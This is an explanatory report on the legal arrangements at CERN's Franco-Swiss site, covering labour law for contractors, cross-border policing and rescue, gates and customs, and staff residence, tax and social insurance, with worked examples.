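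Some contractors' employees work only in France or only in Switzerland. Under territoriality, which applies the law of the country where the work is done, those who crossed the border at work came under two labour laws in one day. The new rule applies one country's law to each contract for its full duration. CERN chooses the country using objective measures, such as floor area for a cleaning contract, as Bataille (2013) explained to the foreign affairs committee of the French National Assembly. The rule took almost twenty years to put in place, and it covers only part of labour law.

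### What employees and firms stood to gain or lose

Bataille used figures from 2013 to show how much the two laws differed. In France, overtime normally began after 35 hours a week. In Switzerland, it began only when employees exceeded the hours in their contract, or a limit of 45 or 50 hours, depending on the job. Employees had five weeks of paid leave in France and four in Switzerland. But pay was higher in Switzerland, where the median full-time wage was nearly 6,000 francs a month, which Bataille put at three times the French figure.

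Employees would usually have gained most from Swiss pay and French hours, and firms from French pay and Swiss hours. A firm that followed the law strictly had to track where each person worked, and might pay two cleaners differently because one of them cleaned the French buildings. According to the Swiss Federal Council, some firms were tempted to be less strict. The employees who went on strike wanted CERN, as the customer, to make the firms apply both laws properly.

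*Travailleurs sous-traitants et statutaires victimes de dangereuses négligences au CERN*, a study based on a personal archive, describes conflicts over accidents, illness and employees' rights between the 1970s and the 1990s, involving both CERN staff and contractors' employees. In 2002 CERN was outsourcing maintenance and cleaning to save money for the Large Hadron Collider, and French and Swiss unions said that employees were suffering as a result (Lalive d'Epinay, 2002, *Le CERN sous le feu des syndicats*). The 2010 agreements did not address outsourcing itself.

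### Why it took from 1994 to 2014

CERN first raised the problem with its host states in June 1994. A working group recommended a Franco-Swiss treaty in 1996, and CERN's legal service drafted one in 1998, but the two states did not adopt it. The Swiss Federal Council dates CERN's request to January 2003, when the Director-General met the two countries' ambassadors to the UN in Geneva, though this was probably a second attempt. By then, construction of the Large Hadron Collider, which involved hundreds of firms, had made the question more pressing, as Pintat noted in a 2013 Senate report.

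A new group of French and Swiss officials considered several solutions:

- **A special labour law for CERN.** The unions wanted this, with the same rules across the whole site. Officials doubted that employers, unions and both countries' authorities would agree on one within a reasonable time. Someone would also have had to keep it up to date as French and Swiss law changed.
- **The law of the firm's home country.** A firm could then have chosen its law by opening an office on the cheaper side of the border. It was also unclear what to do with firms that had no office in either country.
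- **All the labour law of the country where most of the work takes place.** Geneva's representatives preferred this because it was simpler, but France could not reconcile it with EU rules.
- **Part of that country's labour law.** The two governments settled on this.

The Geneva employers' federation supported the result on condition that it applied only at CERN. The canton's union federation was more reserved, but accepted that the new rule improved on the old one. After these consultations, the negotiators added a clause under which CERN helps the host states keep unions and employers informed. The strikes had stopped during the talks.

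The drafts were ready in 2006, and France notified the European Commission of them in March 2007. In November 2008 the Commission asked France not to conclude the agreement, because the subject fell within the EU's powers. The EU adopted a regulation in July 2009 that allows member states to make such treaties with non-EU countries if the Commission authorises them. France applied again in December, and the Commission gave its authorisation on 19 March 2010. It was satisfied that the exception was narrow and did not disturb the EU's general rules on which law governs a contract.

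CERN and both its host states wanted this arrangement, but the EU, which is not a host, delayed it for three years. An organization hosted by an EU member state also has to deal with the EU on any subject where that state has given up the power to act alone.

The parties signed on 18 October 2010 and completed ratification in 2013. The rule came into force in January 2014 for contracts that CERN put out to tender after that date.

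### Why there are two treaties

The Franco-Swiss convention of 1965 applies each country's law to its own part of the site, so France and Switzerland had to amend it to make an exception for contractors. The amending protocol adds this exception to Article II and puts the details in a new Annex 2. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation du protocole d’amendement de la convention* (2012) reproduces the protocol in full.

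CERN is not a party to the 1965 convention, and the protocol could not bind it. The second treaty, between CERN and both hosts, therefore repeats the protocol's main points and sets out CERN's duties. CERN has to work out where most of the work under each contract will take place, tell the firms, and include the necessary clauses in its contracts.

The letters of 1973 confined the convention's annex to the original site, and the protocol amends them to refer to both annexes. Read literally, this could exclude work at Prévessin from the new rule. However, CERN's current rules for firms (CERN, 2025) apply the new rule to the whole CERN site, expressly including Prévessin.

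### How CERN chooses the law

A contractor that works on both the French and Swiss parts of CERN's site is covered by the labour law of the country where the *preponderant share* of its work lies, meaning the larger foreseeable part of what it will do at CERN. This rule applies to services of any kind, whatever the firm's nationality and however short the job, but not to firms that only deliver goods.

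CERN uses one or more of five criteria to determine whether the preponderant share of a contract's work is in France or Switzerland. The Swiss Federal Council gave examples of contracts that might suit each criterion.

| Criterion | Contracts it might suit |
|---|---|
| Location of the workstations | Guarding and access control |
| Expected number and duration of the services | Demolition, masonry, plumbing, fencing |
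| Number of installations or components | Maintenance of lifts, fire detectors, heating |
| Number or floor area of the premises | Cleaning, painting, care of green spaces |
| Number of distribution points | Mail delivery |

CERN states the applicable law in the call for tenders, so that every bidder can work out its labour costs on the same basis. According to CERN's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it appears in section 2.3 of the technical specification. If the preponderant share moves to the other country after the bids arrive but before the contract is signed, CERN has to restart the tender.

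The law that applies when a contract begins applies until the contract ends, including any extensions. CERN's service contracts usually run for three years, and CERN can extend those for recurring work by up to four more. CERN has to make sure that the work takes place mainly where it predicted. If it does not, the same law still applies, but CERN says it would put the contract out to tender again if the change were going to last.

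The choice of labour law applies to each contract rather than to the whole firm. A company with two contracts at CERN may have to apply French law to one and Swiss law to the other, so its employees can still have different conditions from colleagues who do the same job. Employees on the same contract no longer have different conditions, at least for the matters that the rule covers.

### A contract that points both ways

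Suppose CERN wants a firm to maintain 100 ventilation units. Sixty are in France and fairly new. The other forty are in Switzerland. They are old and need more than twice as much work.

| | France | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation units | 60 | 40 |
| Hours of work per unit each year | 20 | 45 |
| Total hours each year | 1,200 | 1,800 |

French law applies if CERN counts installations, because 60% of them are in France, but Swiss law applies if it counts hours, because 60% of them are worked in Switzerland. The Swiss Federal Council's examples suggest counting installations for a maintenance contract, but they are only examples. Under the agreement, CERN must pick whichever criteria are relevant, on the basis of "objective and quantifiable" facts, and both counts meet that description. CERN could also use both criteria together, but the agreement has no rule for weighing them when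 they give different results.

The choice of law affects overtime, leave and pay. On the 2013 figures, a technician who works 40 hours a week under a 40-hour contract would have five hours of overtime every week under French law and none under Swiss law. French law would also give the technician an extra week of leave, but minimum pay rates would probably be higher under Swiss law. If CERN extended the contract to seven years, its original choice of law would apply to 21,000 hours of work.

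Counting hours seems better than counting installations, since the rule is about where people work. CERN might still prefer to count installations, because it knows how many it has and can only estimate the hours. It also has a financial interest in the choice, because higher wages raise the contract price it pays.

The agreement gives firms, employees and unions no way to appeal against CERN's choice of labour law. A firm that dislikes the choice can decline to bid. A union can complain to the French or Swiss government, and either government can call a meeting with CERN. If the meeting doesn't resolve the dispute, it goes to a single arbitrator under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Only France, Switzerland and CERN can use this procedure. The main protection against a biased choice is that CERN must make it publicly, before it knows which firm will win.

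### What the chosen law covers

The chosen law applies to seven matters:

- maximum working time, minimum rest and compensatory time off
- minimum paid leave and public holidays
- minimum pay, including overtime rates
- the conditions on which temporary employment agencies supply workers
- health, safety and hygiene at work
- protection of pregnant women, new mothers, children and young people
- equal treatment of men and women, and other rules against discrimination

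Collective agreements count as well as legislation if the country has declared them generally applicable. This mattered for pay because Switzerland had no national minimum wage in 2013 and relied on minimum rates that employers and unions had agreed for each sector. If an employee's existing contract is more generous than the chosen law, the employee keeps the better terms.

The list closely follows the EU's 1996 directive on posted workers, who are employees sent by a firm in one country to work temporarily in another. According to Bataille, the negotiators had little choice. If a Spanish firm won a contract at CERN and sent its own employees, EU law would let France impose its rules on them only in the matters the directive covers.

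The list does not cover tax or social insurance. It also leaves out hiring, suspension, dismissal and staff representation, for which Annex 2 refers to the usual rules for deciding which law applies, in keeping with territoriality. CERN's *Law Applicable to Contractors' Personnel*, a web page of advice for firms, gives the law of the contractor's country of origin instead. The treaty is the binding text, so a firm that relied on the web page could apply the wrong law to a dismissal.

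Even the treaty settles little for someone who works in both countries every day. EU rules start from the place where the employee usually works, which is hard to determine for an electrician who spends the morning in France and the afternoon in Switzerland. Jean-Luc Reitzer, a member of the French committee who had raised the labour dispute at Basel-Mulhouse airport, objected that problems were likely to arise over hiring and dismissal. Danielle Auroi, for the Greens, found the agreement not clear enough and abstained. Bataille still recommended it, but admitted that it did not solve every problem.

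### Subcontractors

A subcontractor that works on both sides of the border must apply the same law as the main contractor. Otherwise, a firm could avoid paying Swiss wages by handing the whole job to a subcontractor under French law. The main contractor must tell its subcontractors in writing which law applies, and each firm must tell its own employees.

As an exception, a subcontractor who works on only one side of the border applies the ordinary law of that country. A firm with a contract under Swiss law could therefore avoid Swiss law for the work in the French buildings by giving all of it to a subcontractor who never enters the Swiss ones. The Swiss Federal Council told parliament that firms would not be able to use subcontractors to change the law that applies to a contract, which is true of the contract as a whole but not of every job within it.

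### Work permits and residence

A foreign employee deals with only one country about permission to work, the one with the larger share of the contract's work. That country's work permit is valid on the whole CERN site, but only for that contract. If the other country receives an application, it has to send the applicant to the right office.

If the first country does not require a permit, the second cannot require one either. For example, a Polish electrician on a contract under French law needs no French work permit because Poland is in the EU, and therefore needs no Swiss permit for the work at CERN.

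Each country still decides who may reside on its own territory. Bataille expected this to cause contradictions for people from outside the EU, since the right to work and the right to stay often depend on each other. A technician might have a French permit valid for work in CERN's Swiss buildings but no right to stay in Switzerland.

### Inspections and penalties

Labour inspectors and immigration police from either country may check anywhere on the site whether firms are applying the inspecting country's law, and they follow their own procedures on both sides of the border. A Geneva inspector can therefore check in a French building whether a cleaner is getting the Swiss minimum rate. This is a considerable exception to the principle that a state enforces its law only on its own territory.

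French and Swiss inspectors make joint visits if the law of the host state requires it. They were already making joint visits before 2014, according to the Assemblée nationale's impact study. The cantonal labour inspectorate and joint committees of employers and unions carry out checks on the Swiss side, and the labour inspectorate of the department of Ain does so on the French side. CERN warns firms that it may give both countries' authorities personal data about the employees who work on its site.

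The agreement sets no penalties of its own. If a firm breaks the rules, the country whose law applies to the contract prosecutes it under that law, even if the offence took place across the border. CERN is not liable to the firm or its employees as long as it gave the firm the required information.

CERN also has to avoid looking like the employer. Its guidance for the officers who manage service contracts states that a contractor's employees work under the contractor's authority alone. It also mentions the risk of *délit de marchandage*, the French offence of supplying labour for profit in a way that harms the employees or evades labour law.

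### How the arrangement could end

France, Switzerland or CERN can leave the three-party agreement on twelve months' notice, which is less than CERN's host agreements or the radiation agreement require. Contracts concluded before the notice takes effect keep the law that CERN chose for them, so some could stay under that law for several more years.

Leaving that agreement would not cancel the protocol, which is now part of the 1965 convention. France and Switzerland would still be bound to each other by the preponderant share rule, and Annex 2 would still name CERN as the body to apply it. But CERN would no longer have a treaty obligation to do so.

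## Who polices CERN's site, and how do people and goods cross the border inside it?

Like labour inspectors, police officers, fire crews and paramedics may cross the border inside CERN's site to do their work. Police officers have been able to do so in urgent cases since the 1965 convention took effect, and fire crews and paramedics since 2019.

CERN's own guards handle most daily security. Under CERN's access rules (CERN, 2015), the Director-General decides who may enter the fenced site and can ban people from it, and everyone inside must submit to the guards' checks. The rules do not mention a power of arrest. The French or Swiss police handle serious offences, but they need CERN's consent to enter. Monteil told the French Senate that France had also promised to protect the French part of the site and keep order there.

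### Police pursuit across the internal border

In urgent cases, Annex 1 of the Swiss Federal Council's 1965 convention with France lets the police of the country where an offence took place pursue it on the other country's part of the Meyrin site. They can arrest the suspect there and seize stolen property or evidence. They have the same powers if the Director-General urgently asks them to protect the site or restore order.

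They must tell the other country immediately and hand over the suspect and the property to its officers, with a written record for each side. They may use their weapons only in self-defence. Their own country's law governs what they do, so a Swiss officer who makes an arrest in a French building follows Swiss law. If the officer injures a bystander, the bystander has to sue in Switzerland, where the court must treat the injury as if it had happened on Swiss soil.

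The annex does not define urgency, but Swiss police who learn of a theft a week after it happened would probably have to ask France for help through the ordinary channels, as they would if the suspect were in Lyon.

### A theft on the Swiss part

Suppose someone steals an oscilloscope from a laboratory on the Swiss part of the Meyrin site. Geneva police enter with CERN's consent, chase the thief across the border and arrest him in a building on the French side. They must then hand the thief and the oscilloscope over to the French police. The next step depends on the thief's nationality.

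**If the thief is a French national**, France prosecutes under French law, although the theft took place in Switzerland. Article 9 of the annex has each country try its own nationals for offences on the other's part of the site. This avoids an extradition problem, since France does not extradite its own nationals. But Article 9 is not limited to people who cross the border, so, read literally, it also requires a French court to try a French technician whom Swiss police arrest in the Swiss laboratory. The annex does not explain how the police would transfer the technician to France.

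If the suspect is a national of a third country, such as an Indian engineer, Article 9 does not apply, and Switzerland can prosecute because the theft took place on its soil. If the engineer is arrested just across the border, the French police may hold them for up to 48 hours while waiting for Switzerland to request a provisional arrest, the first step towards extradition. Once the request arrives, the ordinary extradition rules between the two countries apply. Without a request, the annex gives France no further ground for holding the engineer.

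The thief's job at CERN would make no difference, because immunity covers only official acts. Dual nationality might matter, because the annex has no rule for a thief who is both French and Swiss, and each country could claim jurisdiction.

### The gap for fire and medical services

The 1965 negotiators provided for police but not for fire crews. France and Switzerland agreed in 1987 to help each other in disasters, but according to Saury, no text covered a rescue crew working on the other country's part of the site outside a joint operation. It was therefore unclear which country's courts would deal with any damage the crew caused.

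The start-up of the Large Hadron Collider drew more attention to the risks of accidents. In December 2013, after consulting the fire services of Geneva and the neighbouring French department of Ain, CERN's Director-General proposed a legal framework for rescue operations. It took two treaties:

- CERN and its two host states signed an agreement on how their rescue services work together on 8 December 2016, and it came into force on 15 August 2017.
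- France and Switzerland amended Annex 1 through an exchange of letters in March and May 2017. The amendment has been in force since 31 October 2019.

The second treaty took longer because the French parliament had to approve it. According to the Sénat's explanatory notes, it extended to rescuers the rules that determine which courts try offences and hear claims for damages. In an emergency, either country's fire and medical services may now work on the other's part of the site, at the Director-General's request or on their own initiative.

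Some of this was already happening. Olga Givernet, a member of the French National Assembly whose constituency includes part of CERN, said that the practice was well established and that the amendment removed a legal uncertainty. Both treaties let crews come on their own initiative, although Fuchs (2019), who presented the amendment to the Assembly's foreign affairs committee, assured Givernet that crews would come only when CERN called them.

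### Who commands a rescue

The 2016 *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française*, which is separate from the 2010 radiation agreement, leaves CERN to judge how serious an emergency is. If CERN needs help, it calls the rescue service of the country where the emergency is. A host state's rescue crews can also enter without being asked if a fire or serious accident needs immediate action and endangers people or the state's security. CERN's premises remain inviolable, but in these cases the agreement treats the Director-General's consent as given.

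CERN commands the operation by default. A host can take over if it believes its own security is at risk, if CERN says it cannot manage, or for any other reason it gives to CERN. The last ground is so broad that a host could take command almost whenever it wanted. It would still have to consult CERN about its methods, including their possible effects on the laboratory's equipment.

The parties pay their own costs and waive claims against each other for property that rescuers damage, unless someone acted intentionally or with gross negligence. If rescuers harm outsiders or their property, the party in command pays the compensation. CERN's fire service may also leave the site to help people in danger nearby until the host state's service arrives.

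The two treaties cover different areas. The 2016 agreement applies to all of CERN's fenced land and underground installations, but Annex 1 applies only to the original Meyrin site, and most of the Large Hadron Collider's tunnel lies elsewhere. If a Geneva crew went down a shaft in the Pays de Gex to support the French, the 2016 agreement would apply, but the annex's rules on courts, read literally, would not. The 1987 disaster agreement might fill that gap.

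### How often outside crews come

According to the Sénat, CERN's own fire and rescue service had 57 staff in 2018 and handled nearly all emergencies at the site without outside crews. Saury gives the number of times the French and Swiss services came in 2016 and 2017.

| Service | Type of operation | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ain | Support at fires | 0 | 3 |
| Ain | Help for people | 1 | 0 |
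| Ain | Pollution clean-up | 0 | 1 |
| Geneva | Support at fires | 1 | 0 |
| Geneva | Help for people | 1 | 0 |
| Geneva | Bomb disposal | 2 | 3 |
| Both services | All types | 5 | 7 |

CERN requested all of the Ain service's operations except the clean-up, and none of the Geneva service's. The Swiss police called the Geneva service for bomb disposal, and it responded to the other two emergencies after calls to its alarm centre. In those two years, neither service stood in for the other across the border, and they carried out no joint operations. The new rules are therefore mainly a precaution against a large accident.

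### From one entrance to a tunnel and a gate

According to Saury, only three markers show where the border runs at the Meyrin site. Saury thought this made it even more necessary for rescuers to have clear rules.

France and Switzerland originally controlled the border by keeping the French entrance shut. Article VI of the 1965 convention barred people and goods from using it, with a few exceptions, such as French police taking a suspect out to France. Someone who lived in France and worked in a building on the French part of the site had to enter through Switzerland. French officials on duty could also enter that way, in uniform if necessary, as long as they showed their papers.

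The Prévessin site made this impractical. In 1973 the two governments replaced the French entrance with a single passage, a road tunnel under the RN 84, a French main road, to join CERN's old land to its new land. The tunnel is in France, but people can use it to drive between French and Swiss territory without passing a border post. Switzerland therefore set conditions in its own letters with CERN, the *Echange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973):

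- Only people working for CERN and travelling within the site for their work may use the tunnel, along with official visitors whom CERN escorts.
- Only CERN's own goods may pass, and only after they have cleared French or Swiss customs. Contractors' equipment has to go through a customs office.
- Arriving on the Swiss part through the tunnel does not give anyone the right to leave the site and enter the rest of Switzerland.
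- CERN's guards check the traffic, and CERN sends Swiss customs regular records of goods. Swiss officers may make spot checks from a post near the tunnel, and CERN must close the tunnel at once if they ask it to in an emergency.

Switzerland thus left routine control of a border crossing to CERN, which has no police powers but can discipline its staff. CERN's *Information Note on the Rules for Use of the Tunnel* (1998) barred staff from using the tunnel to go to the bank or a restaurant, or to get to work from home. They could carry a snack, a small musical instrument, or records borrowed from the staff record club, but not skis, cameras or alcohol. CERN's property needed a signed transfer slip, and the guards could seize property that lacked one.

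Even with the tunnel, commuters from France still had to go through the Swiss entrances. In 2004 France and Switzerland amended their *Echange de lettres des 18 juin/5 juillet 1973* to allow a second passage, a gate at the Saint-Genis-Pouilly roundabout in France. According to CERN's *Gate E to the Meyrin site*, the aim was to reduce congestion at two nearby customs posts. The gate was originally for CERN's officials living in France. In 2006 the two governments temporarily admitted scientific and technical personnel and contractors' employees, until works at Geneva airport and a tram line were finished, but contractors' employees may still use the gate twenty years later.

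### Who may use which gate

CERN's *Access* page lists the current entrances to the Meyrin site. Gate B is closed to vehicles until February 2027, according to a CERN notice (2026).

| Entrance | Who may use it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Gate A | Pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles | Always |
| Gate B | Pedestrians and cyclists, during the works | Until 7 February 2027 |
| Gate C | Pedestrians and cyclists | Always |
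| Gate C | Vehicles | Weekdays, 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. |
| Gate D | Delivery vehicles | Weekdays, 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. |
| Gate E, in France | CERN personnel and contractors' employees | Weekdays, 6.30 a.m. to 8 p.m. |
| Jura gate | Pedestrians | Always |
| Road tunnel | Vehicles with authorisation | Weekdays, 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. |

CERN's *Rules for the Use of Gate "E"* (2018) require users to carry an identity card or passport, and a visa if they need one, in addition to their CERN access card. Users who live in France and are neither Swiss nor EU citizens must also carry their French residence permit. Guards may inspect the car, including the boot and the engine compartment. Users may bring their children to CERN's nursery school, but they need special permission to drive through the site to the other country.

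### Customs for equipment and deliveries

Switzerland is outside the EU's customs union, so the border through the Meyrin site is also an external customs border of the EU. CERN's privileges exempt it from most taxes and duties, but not from customs paperwork. CERN's import-export service must handle everything the organization imports or exports, according to CERN's *Shipping and Deliveries*. Contractors have to clear their own equipment through customs.

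A supplier's country affects where CERN wants the goods to arrive, as CERN's delivery guidelines explain:

- **Switzerland.** Goods normally go to Meyrin. For deliveries worth more than 100 francs, a customs form lets the supplier leave value added tax (VAT) off the invoice.
- **France.** CERN prefers delivery to Meyrin here too, because the goods then count as exports. If they go to Prévessin, CERN has to pay French VAT and may wait more than three months for a refund.
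- **Other EU countries.** Goods can go to either site. For Prévessin, the supplier needs an exemption form, which French customs accept for goods but not for services.
- **The rest of the world.** Air freight preferably goes to Meyrin because clearance is easier in Geneva.

CERN can then move goods between its sites itself. A pump made in France for use at Prévessin might be exported to Switzerland and come back through the tunnel. But the customs declaration costs 65 francs, so CERN does not need to export a French delivery if the VAT is less than that. Very heavy equipment for installation in France, and urgent orders for use there, can go straight to Prévessin.

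Contractors face a similar detour. In *Executer un chantier de Construction au CERN*, Arenas (2023) told building firms that their workers and materials enter the Meyrin site from Switzerland, even for a job on the French part. A French firm bringing materials from France must therefore clear Swiss customs for such a job, although it follows French labour law and, unless CERN has its own rules, French building standards.

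### What Schengen changed

In December 2008 Switzerland began to apply the rules of the Schengen area, which already included France. Schengen members normally do not check passports at the borders between them. Until then, the border inside CERN was an external Schengen border, and in its 1998 note CERN reminded tunnel users to comply with the Schengen agreements. A physicist visiting for a few weeks can now enter both countries on one short-stay visa.

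Schengen did not give anyone the right to live or work in both countries, and it did not end customs checks. Officers may still stop a car to see what it is carrying. The 2018 rules for Gate E, written almost ten years after Switzerland joined Schengen, allow only personal effects that need no customs declaration. A CERN employee who buys a television in France and takes it home to Geneva has to declare it at an ordinary border post.

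## What residence, tax and social security rules apply to CERN's staff?

CERN employees need papers from both France and Switzerland, whichever country they live in, because they work on both sides of the border. They depend much less on either country for tax and social insurance, since CERN has its own income tax, health insurance and pension fund.

Most scientists who work at CERN are not its employees. In 2018, according to the Sénat, CERN had about 2,500 staff and almost 12,000 *users*, scientists from other institutions who work on CERN's experiments. Their home institutions still employ them, so CERN's tax and insurance schemes mostly do not apply to them.

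### A Swiss card and a French card

The Swiss foreign ministry gives CERN staff a *carte de légitimation*, which serves as a residence permit and as proof of their status. The French foreign ministry gives a *titre de séjour spécial*, or special residence permit, to staff who move to France for the job. Staff who live in Switzerland instead get a French *attestation de fonctions*, which certifies that they work for CERN but does not let them live in France.

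According to CERN's *French cards*, France requires a contract of more than three months and more than half of normal working time for a card. Switzerland has the same two conditions, and a visiting scientist's home institution must also be outside Switzerland, according to CERN's guide to the Swiss cards.

| Employed staff | Swiss document | French document |
|---|---|---|
| Non-French, moved to France for the job | Carte de légitimation | Titre de séjour spécial |
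| French and living in France, or already resident there | Carte de légitimation | Usually none |
| Living in Switzerland, any nationality | Carte de légitimation | Attestation de fonctions |

Since August 2013, France has issued no cards to most CERN staff who are French or were already living in France. CERN sends the French foreign ministry a monthly list of their names so that they keep their immunity, according to CERN's *Documents issued by the french ministry of foreign affairs and international development*. Anyone who had lived in France for more than three months before CERN reported their recruitment counts as already resident.

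France and Switzerland each issue different types of card depending on an employee's grade. Employees promoted to grade 5 or 9 have to change cards, and those in grades 9 and 10 have diplomatic status. New arrivals in France have two months to apply for the special permit. If they miss the deadline, they can lose their right to the permit and therefore to a tax-free car with green number plates.

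Switzerland introduced a new model of its legitimation card on 2 March 2026. It shows the words "residence permit" and the holder's passport number, according to CERN's *New Swiss legitimation cards models as of 2 March 2026*. Older cards remain valid until their expiry date.

### What the cards allow

Each card shows that, in the country that issued it, the holder has immunity from jurisdiction for official acts. In France this immunity covers everyone with the status of CERN personnel, including users. France gives people on contracts of three to six months a card without the other privileges.

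The carte de légitimation and the titre de séjour spécial count as residence permits in the Schengen area. A non-European holder can therefore visit other Schengen countries without a visa for up to 90 days in any 180, according to CERN's *Schengen area*. But neither card is an identity document. CERN's *Reminder* states that staff need a valid passport or identity card even to cross from the Pays de Gex into Geneva.

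### Which users need cards

Users need documents from both France and Switzerland if they are registered for more than 90 days and spend on average at least 55% of their time at CERN, according to CERN's *What you need to know about Swiss and French cards*. Many users spend much less time there. Non-Europeans with an average presence of 5 to 50%, or with a short full-time contract, need a *convention d'accueil* (hosting agreement) instead, according to CERN's *Stay in the Host-States*.

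Users from Swiss universities have to keep or obtain an ordinary Swiss permit. For those from outside Europe, this also restricts where they can live, because they would need a cross-border permit to commute from France to a Swiss employer. Switzerland gives these permits to non-Europeans only if they have a right to long-term residence in France, and the special French permit does not count as one. An Indian physicist employed by the University of Geneva must therefore normally live in Switzerland, while an Indian colleague employed by CERN can live in either country.

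### Whether a spouse can work

The cards let an employee's family live in the host states but not work there. Spouses can get permission to work in both countries, but the procedures differ.

**In Switzerland**, a spouse who wants to work exchanges the family member's card for a *Ci permit*. Switzerland introduced this permit in 1996, and CERN says it is exempt from the usual rules on recruiting foreigners. The spouse must live in Switzerland with the employee, according to CERN's *Work permits for family members*. The Permanent Mission of Switzerland warns that nobody may work with the card alone, even as a volunteer.

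**In France**, a non-European spouse who holds a special permit can get a work permit at CERN's request, CERN announced. This covers salaried jobs, self-employment and regulated professions such as medicine. For salaried jobs, the French ministry decides case by case and asks for a job offer that respects the minimum wage. Self-employed applicants must submit a business plan, according to CERN's *Conditions and means of access to the French labour market*.

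A non-European spouse who lives in France may be unable to get a permit to work in Geneva. The Ci permit is only for families who live in Switzerland, and the special French permit does not qualify anyone for a cross-border permit. CERN states the second rule in its guidance about users, but the same rule would seem to exclude spouses.

### CERN's own income tax

CERN taxes its employees' salaries and family benefits on its own scale, and neither host state taxes them again. CERN traces this internal tax to the 2004 protocol on its privileges in other member states and to a Council decision of September 2005. The tax applied retroactively from January 2005. Each year CERN gives its employees a certificate to show the tax office.

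France requires more tax paperwork from CERN staff than Switzerland does. Everyone who lives in France must file a tax return, even if all their income comes from CERN. They must also declare any bank account outside France every year, according to CERN's *Income tax declaration in France*. In Switzerland, non-Swiss employees with no other income normally need not file, according to CERN's *Income tax declaration in Switzerland*. However, they must file if they own property there, or if their spouse is Swiss or has taxable income.

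France and Switzerland both tax an employee's other income, such as rent. Countries whose tax rates rise with income often count exempt income when setting the rate on taxable income, a method called the *taux effectif* (effective rate) in French. France does not do this with CERN salaries, according to its tax authority's official commentary, BOFiP's *Calcul de l'impôt en fonction de la règle du « taux effectif »* (2012).

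The difference can be large. An example is an employee with a CERN salary of €90,000 and €20,000 in rent, under a simplified tax that charges nothing on the first €10,000, 10% on the next €20,000 and 30% above that.

| | CERN salary ignored | CERN salary counted for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Income used to set the rate | €20,000 | €110,000 |
| Tax on that income | €1,000 | €26,000 |
| Share of it due on the rent | All of it | 20/110 |
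| Tax the employee pays | €1,000 | €4,727 |

France uses the method in the first column. CERN refers couples in Switzerland to the cantonal tax office to find out which scale applies to the spouse's income.

Users do not get this exemption on the salaries their universities pay them. A user who lives in France has to declare that salary there, even if the home country taxes it. If the two countries have a tax treaty, it determines which of them may tax the salary. Some users also receive a cost-of-living allowance that CERN passes on from their home institution. The allowance is not subject to the internal tax, and both host states treat it as ordinary income.

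### Tax on pensions

CERN's internal tax stops when an employee retires, and France and Switzerland then tax the pension as ordinary income. They tax the unemployment benefit that CERN pays to former staff the same way.

UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, challenged France's taxation of pensions. Its headquarters agreement exempted "salaries and emoluments" from tax, but in 2003 an arbitral tribunal ruled that the exemption did not cover the pensions of former officials living in France. French tax guidance (BOFiP) applies the same reasoning to retired staff of every international organization, except former officials of the European Communities. Austria, by contrast, exempts CERN pensions under a 1989 agreement, according to GAC-EPA, the association of CERN pensioners.

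French residents may also owe social levies of 9.1% on a CERN pension (GAC-EPA, 2025). The levies apply if a compulsory French health scheme covers the pensioner, which it does if they also draw a French pension. A retiree with a CERN pension of €60,000 and a small French pension from an earlier job would therefore owe €5,460 a year more than a colleague with only the same CERN pension. Some local health offices wrongly issue certificates that exempt such people from the levies, which GAC-EPA calls a recurring error.

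### Health insurance and pensions

CERN's employees belong to the CERN Health Insurance Scheme and the CERN Pension Fund instead of the French and Swiss national schemes, so an employee who moves from Geneva to France keeps the same cover. Employees of CERN's contractors come under national social insurance.

Membership of the health scheme is compulsory only during the contract. According to CERN (2026), people who leave can stay in it if they apply within 30 days. They can then stay for up to twelve months or for as long as they receive unemployment benefit. Pensioners who live in Switzerland may be able to get an exemption from the compulsory Swiss health insurance.

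The spouse of a CERN staff member can come under a national social security scheme through their own job. A spouse who lives in France and works in Geneva, for example, pays Swiss social contributions and can choose between Swiss and French health insurance.

### A family in Saint-Genis-Pouilly

Renata is a Brazilian physicist in grade 6 at CERN. She moved to Saint-Genis-Pouilly, in France, with her Italian husband Paolo, an accountant in Geneva, and their nine-year-old daughter Bianca, who is also Italian.

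**Permits.** Renata has a Swiss card and a French special permit. Paolo and Bianca can live in France as EU citizens and can also apply for special permits, and Paolo needs one to drive the family's green-plated car. Neither gets a Swiss card, because Switzerland does not issue the card to family members living in France. Paolo works in Geneva on a cross-border permit, which he can get because he is Italian. If he were Brazilian, he would probably have to look for a job in France, or the family would have to move to Switzerland.

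**Tax.** CERN taxes Renata's salary. Geneva deducts tax from Paolo's. The couple also declare his pay in France, which gives them a credit so that they do not pay twice. They list their Swiss bank accounts and send the tax office Renata's certificate from CERN. If they lived in Geneva, Renata would still have to file a return, because Paolo has taxable income.

CERN's health insurance scheme covers Renata and can normally cover Bianca through her. Paolo has Swiss or French insurance through his own job. If Renata lost her job, Bianca might need a new insurer.

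### When the job ends

Renata has to hand in her cards when her contract ends. If she wants to stay in France, she must ask the prefecture, the local office of the French state, about an ordinary residence permit during the last two months of the contract. CERN's guidance on the French cards mentions no grace period after that. Her marriage to an EU citizen should make her application easier than a single Brazilian colleague's.

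Switzerland lets employees who live there stay two more months, and interns two more weeks. Their cards remain valid during this time, according to CERN's *Rules applicable to members of personnel residing in Switzerland*, a notice published in 2026. Anyone who wants to stay longer must apply to the cantonal population office and show that they can support themselves. As a guide, the Mission permanente de la Suisse's *Notice informative sur la suite du séjour en Suisse* (2025) puts monthly needs in Geneva at 3,068 francs for one person and about 5,152 francs for a couple with one child.

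A former employee's options depend considerably on nationality. An EU citizen can get a six-month permit to look for work. A Brazilian first needs an employer willing to apply for a permit, which the canton approves only under strict conditions, for example for highly qualified people with skills the labour market needs. Retiring staff have an easier route and, whatever their nationality, can apply to stay in Switzerland without working if they are at least 55 and have lived and worked there for the previous five years without a break, or ten years for early retirement.

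### Who gains from where people live

According to the Sénat, 70% of CERN's staff and 55% of its pensioners live in France. About 1,000 of the 2,500 staff were French, so even if all of them lived in France, around half of the other 1,500 would have to live there too to reach 70%.

France gains from what these households spend. The estimate that CERN is worth 500 million euros a year to the French economy includes their salaries and pensions, but probably overstates the benefit because people who live in France also shop in Geneva. France also taxes the pensions, but it gives up income tax on the salaries of about 1,750 people who use its roads and schools. Since 2023 it has not charged residence tax on main homes either, though owners still pay property tax.

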